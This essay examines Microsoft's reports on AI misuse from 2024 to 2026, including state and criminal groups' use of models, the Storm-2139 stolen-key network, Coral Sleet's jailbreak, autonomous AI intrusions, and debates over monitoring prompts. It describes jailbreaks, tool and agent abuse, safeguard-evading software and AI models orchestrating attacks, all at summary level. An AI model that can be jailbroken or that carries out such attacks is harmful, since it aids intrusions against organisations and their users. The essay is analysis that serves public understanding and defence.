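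Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why Microsoft didn't build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". On the same day as the report, Microsoft published the sixth issue of its security bulletin Cyber Signals, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), which combined short versions of the profiles with promotion for one such tool, Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security analysts. Microsoft reported that in its own randomised trial of 149 people, those using the assistant were 44% more accurate and 26% faster. The participants were novices in security, so the figures may not apply to experienced analysts.

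McGraw's proposal would nevertheless have done little about most of the activity in the profiles. A more secure model might refuse more requests for malicious code, but it would still translate a technical paper or correct a harmless script, because it cannot detect that the user works for a foreign intelligence service.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was more concerned about privacy. In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, Schneier (2024) argued that the companies could have known what the hackers were doing only by spying on chatbot sessions. One reader replied that the companies might have detected the hackers by other means and then noticed they were using chatbots, which is close to Microsoft's own description. Schneier was right that somebody or something had to examine the conversations, but by Microsoft's account, the company didn't find the groups by searching through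 everyone's prompts.

Other people objected to the word "spying" because everyone expects a cloud provider to monitor its service. Schneier and Barath Raghavan answered them in *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (2024) by comparing internet users to fisheries scientists who each took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so failed to see how far stocks had fallen over several generations. If expectations of privacy have fallen in the same way, monitoring isn't acceptable just because customers expect it. This answers the objection well, but a provider could still defend what Microsoft and OpenAI say they did on other grounds, since an investigation that starts from a known hacker's server should expose far fewer innocent people's conversations than a general search.

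## What Microsoft's later reports say about AI misuse

After February 2024, Microsoft kept publishing on AI misuse, and by late 2026 it was describing attacks in which AI carried out many of the steps itself. Its evidence includes propaganda posted online, malware, and data from customers' systems. Only some of this evidence concerns how people used the models on Azure.

### The count of state propaganda made with AI

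The Microsoft Digital Defense Report is the company's yearly public report on cyber threats. The 2025 edition charts AI-generated content from state groups since January 2023 (Microsoft, 2025). According to California Insider, the count for July 2025 was more than 200, over four times the count for July 2024 and over ten times the count for July 2023.

Microsoft's chart counts samples of content that it judged to be AI-made and the work of state groups, by the date someone posted them on a media platform. The samples come from influence operations, which try to sway public opinion, for instance with digital copies of trusted newsreaders. The chart doesn't count hacking attempts or accounts on any AI service, although California Insider's headline called the finding an increase in cyberattacks.

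State groups probably posted much more AI content in 2025, though the numbers are small. If the July 2025 total was just over 200, the figure a year earlier was about 50 at most, so a few busy groups or some extra analysts could explain much of the rise. Microsoft also had to find the content and recognise it as AI-made, which gets harder as fakes improve. The chart doesn't show whose models the groups used, so it would count a video made with an Azure model the same as one made with free software on a propagandist's own computer.

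### The comparison of phishing emails

In an infographic, Microsoft gives a click-through rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts". The figures match the results of an experiment that Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues published in 2024. They divided 101 participants into four groups. The click-through rate was 12% for generic phishing emails and 54% for personalised emails that an AI system had researched and written. But it was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

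Most of the gap is therefore between generic and personalised emails, and AI did no better than a skilled person. But AI lets a criminal research and write to thousands of people, far more than an expert would have time to study. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so a single click moves a group's rate by four percentage points.

### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

At least 52% of attacks with a known motive were for extortion or ransom, and 4% were for espionage alone, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). The most detailed case of Azure OpenAI misuse in the 2025 report also involves criminals.

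In July 2024 Microsoft discovered a network, which it calls Storm-2139, that used stolen API keys to access several AI services, including Azure OpenAI. An API key is a secret code that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Developers in the network wrote software to get around the services' safeguards, providers adapted and distributed it, and end users made thousands of abusive images with it, including celebrity deepfakes and sexually explicit, misogynistic and violent material.

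Microsoft traced the network using open-source intelligence (research in public sources) and provenance tools, which help establish where content came from. Its account doesn't mention abuse monitoring or human review, so it's unclear whether flagged prompts provided the first clue.

In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil complaint in a federal court in Virginia to take over the main internet domain the network used to communicate. That gave it more evidence, and in February 2025 it amended the complaint to name the main developers and providers. Some users went silent, while others blamed each other or published personal details of lawyers and investigators. Whistleblowers came forward with names. In March 2025 Microsoft referred the case to American, British and European law enforcement. This account depends mainly on Microsoft's own evidence, because a complaint sets out one side's allegations.

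A lawsuit made sense because Microsoft's usual remedy, suspending the customer, would have punished the victim of the theft. Cancelling a stolen key stops anyone from using it, but a network with more stolen keys can switch to another.

A request made with a stolen key appears to come from the customer who owns the key. If abuse monitoring flags the images, Microsoft emails the owner, who then has to explain requests that nobody in the company made. That email may be the first sign of the theft. A sudden change in use can also be a sign, for example if an accountancy firm that has only ever summarised invoices starts requesting hundreds of celebrity portraits. Microsoft advises customers to change their keys regularly and set up alerts for unusual activity.

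State hackers could use stolen keys too, and would be harder to spot if their requests were as ordinary as many of those in the 2024 profiles. The stolen key's account would also give no clue to the group's identity, although analysts might recognise the server that sent the requests. Microsoft found that Iranian state groups had already used fraudulent or compromised Azure subscriptions, including student and trial accounts, to control infected machines and extract stolen email, but it doesn't say that they used AI models there.

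The 2025 report also recommends human review of suspicious queries to AI systems and calls logging "foundational" for detecting incidents, though it acknowledges that logging conversations may raise privacy concerns. Microsoft gives no figures from Azure to support either recommendation. The Storm-2139 case doesn't provide that evidence either, because Microsoft doesn't explain what part, if any, stored prompts played in it.

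### How Coral Sleet used AI

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) uses state-linked groups as its main examples. Two of them, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, are connected with North Korea's practice of placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. The workers send home their wages, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year according to Microsoft's 2025 report.

Coral Sleet, a North Korean group formerly called Storm-1877, used AI across much of its operation. It and other North Korean groups used AI to study job adverts and learn which skills and vocabulary would make a false identity believable. Coral Sleet also used agentic tools, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps, to build fake company websites, set up remote servers, and test and deploy malware. It wrote and rewrote parts of its malware with AI coding tools, and jailbroke a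 model to get malicious code. This goes well beyond what Microsoft reported in 2024, when another North Korean group, Emerald Sleet, was using AI to help with basic scripts.

Some of the evidence comes from the malware itself. In a program called OtterCookie, analysts found green tick emojis marking successful requests, red crosses marking errors, and conversational comments such as "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". Microsoft considers these consistent with AI-assisted coding. Analysts can't tell from such traces which model was used, and plenty of harmless code now looks the same. But they can find these traces in malware on a victim's computer, without reading anyone's prompts.

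Microsoft doesn't name the model that Coral Sleet jailbroke or explain how it knows about the jailbreak. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the information came from a provider's logs, a server the group left exposed, or somewhere else.

Jasper Sleet often used AI for more mundane tasks. The group asked AI for lists of names to suit particular nationalities, and used an app called Faceswap to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents. Once hired, the workers used AI for translation, technical questions and messages to colleagues. Microsoft gives "help me respond to this email" as an example of a prompt they might use, which is also a prompt that honest employees use.

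Microsoft found that attackers mainly used AI to produce text, code or media, while people still chose the targets and decided when to deploy malware. It hadn't yet seen attackers use agentic AI on a large scale, and it described malware that queries an AI model while running as "experimental and uneven". Five months earlier, two Microsoft executives had made a stronger claim in the introduction to the company's 2025 report, writing that autonomous malware and AI agents were "now capable of adapting their tactics on the fly".

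### Attacks that need less human help

Evidence of autonomous attacks grew quickly over the next few months. Microsoft (2026) announced its next Digital Defense Report on 1 October 2026, and in November Microsoft (2026) published an employee's summary of the report for heads of security. The summary divides the growth of autonomy into three periods.

Between September and November 2025, AI helped to orchestrate a real espionage campaign. Anthropic reported the case and said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model. Anthropic found the campaign on its own service, so Microsoft's first example of the trend came from another provider's monitoring.

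From April to June 2026, models carried out complete attacks in laboratories. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar result with GPT-5.5 on its own simulated network, in an attack it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network in the 32-step test, so that test doesn't show that the models would have escaped notice.

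Autonomous attacks appeared in the real world in July 2026. The security company Sysdig documented the first automated ransomware extortion attack, which it named JADEPUFFER, and Microsoft saw AI-orchestrated intrusions with some of the same elements. The attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services running software with known flaws, which organisations could have fixed with ordinary updates. This fits the view of Microsoft's attack testers that AI reduces the effort an attack takes without creating a new class of attack.

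Microsoft adds that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low, and that people still direct most complex intrusions to a meaningful extent. Short accounts can easily lose this caution. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, accurately introduced the report as a preview of how AI is changing attacks, "including by automating ransomware attacks", but a reader might think such attacks were already common.

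In the report, Microsoft says the median time between someone discovering a flaw in the wild and someone weaponizing it is under 24 hours. It also says researchers and companies published nearly 40,000 software flaws in the first half of 2026. AI probably contributed to both, but neither figure shows how many attackers used it.

A less noticed estimate is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about seven months behind closed models at orchestrating attacks. When a hacker runs one on a private computer, no provider checks the prompts. If the estimate is right, monitoring the customers of a new closed model may delay hackers' access to a particular ability by little more than half a year. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the model can find.

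Attackers have since gone further with agents. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used a hacking framework called ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for the secrets that applications use to prove their identity. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations. In March, Microsoft had described such use of agents as early experimentation.

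### The attack figures for Azure AI

In the 2026 report, Microsoft also says that four techniques made up roughly 90% of the attack activity it observed in "telemetry from Azure AI workloads", meaning data from the AI systems that customers run on Azure. Microsoft's summary lists the techniques without defining them, so the explanations below follow ordinary usage.

| Technique | Share | What it usually involves | Who may be responsible |
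|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious link injection | 52% | Getting an AI system to read or pass on a harmful link | An outsider attacking the customer or its users |
| Jailbreaks | 16% | Talking a model out of its rules | An outsider, one of the customer's users, or the customer |
| Tool and agent abuse | 12% | Making an AI system misuse the tools it can operate | Usually an outsider or a user |
| Identity and credential abuse | 10% | Using stolen keys or accounts | An outsider posing as the customer |

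These figures mainly measure attacks on customers' systems. Microsoft presents them as examples of what attackers are doing to AI, under the heading "AI has become an attack surface". A customer who asks a model to write a phishing email isn't attacking the model, and the request would fit none of the four categories.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A policyholder might jailbreak an insurer's claims assistant into promising a payment, which is an attack on the insurer. A criminal with an Azure account might use the same trick to get malware, which is misuse of the model. The 16% may include both. Credential abuse also overlaps with misuse, since the Storm-2139 network attacked Azure customers by stealing their keys and then misused the models.

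The percentages come without a total, so 16% could represent thousands of attempts or millions. They also don't separate state groups from criminals or amateurs. A company could use the figures to decide which defences to buy first, but they don't show how often customers misuse Azure's models.

Theft of access has continued since Storm-2139. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on LiteLLM gateways, which pass requests from a company's applications to various AI models. The attackers collected credentials and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft's (2026) main takeaways from the 2026 report include the theft of "AI serving capacity", in which a thief runs a model at someone else's expense.

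Criminals also want users' conversations with AI. Malicious browser extensions that posed as AI assistants reached nearly 900,000 installations and more than 20,000 organisations, and collected chat histories that often contained code and passwords. The extensions didn't break into a provider's store of prompts, but the case shows that saved prompts are worth stealing, so keeping them anywhere carries a risk.

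### What Microsoft can see, and what it sells

Microsoft is well placed to study attacks because many organisations use its email, login systems and cloud. Microsoft (2026) says it processes more than 165 trillion security signals and screens 5.2 billion emails a day. An AI company can see a hacker's request for a script but usually can't see whether the hacker used it. Microsoft may later find the script on a victim's computer, as it found OtterCookie, and can connect it with the group's other activity.

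The number of signals is a poor guide to the number of attacks, since a signal can be something as minor as an unusual login. The daily number has also grown from 100 trillion in the 2025 report, so some increases between editions may reflect better coverage. Microsoft can see the least where its products are absent, including on attackers' own machines.

Microsoft also has a commercial reason to stress the danger. *AI as tradecraft* ends with long lists of Microsoft products for detecting and managing the threats it describes, including Defender, Purview, Sentinel and Security Copilot. In the 2025 report, Microsoft told security leaders that "AI-powered defense is essential" while selling such defences. The phishing infographic has the same problem, because a buyer who sees 54% against 12% will worry more than one who also learns that human experts scored 54%.

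This doesn't make the reports false. Microsoft's statements that AI-orchestrated attacks are still rare and that attackers get in through old flaws deserve some trust because they weaken its own sales pitch. Dramatic figures given without a total or a named source call for more caution.

### Whether Microsoft kept its promise to inform the public

In February 2024 Microsoft committed to telling the public, as appropriate, about the nature and extent of AI misuse by the groups it tracks, and about its own response. It has since published a good deal about the nature of the misuse, including how North Korean groups moved from asking for basic scripts to using agents for much of their preparation.

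These reports don't show how widespread state-linked misuse of Microsoft's AI services is. The chart in the 2025 report counts propaganda made with any company's model. *AI as tradecraft* gives no number for state-linked users of Azure OpenAI or any other Microsoft AI service, and doesn't explain how the company would have found them. Microsoft's ten main takeaways from the 2026 report don't include a number either, and it can't be calculated from the Azure attack shares.

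The closest thing to a count is Microsoft's statement that it has disrupted "thousands of accounts" associated with fraudulent IT workers. Microsoft doesn't say which services the accounts were on. A worker with a false identity needs email and other ordinary accounts, so the total may include few AI accounts or none.

Microsoft may have innocent reasons for its silence. State hackers may prefer ChatGPT or open-weight models to a business service that bills its customers, in which case Microsoft would have few cases to report. Microsoft may also fear that details would help a group work out how analysts caught it. But a yearly total would reveal very little, and it would be useful even if it were zero.

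Microsoft was much more open about Storm-2139. It gave dates, explained broadly how it had traced the network, and named people in a public court filing. The group wasn't state-affiliated, and the lawsuit obliged Microsoft to set out its case, so the 2024 promise had little to do with the disclosure. But the case shows that Microsoft can describe misuse of Azure OpenAI in some detail without ruining an investigation. For state-linked users, it could at least publish how many accounts it closed each year, and how many it found through tracked infrastructure, automated checks, human review or a tip from another company.
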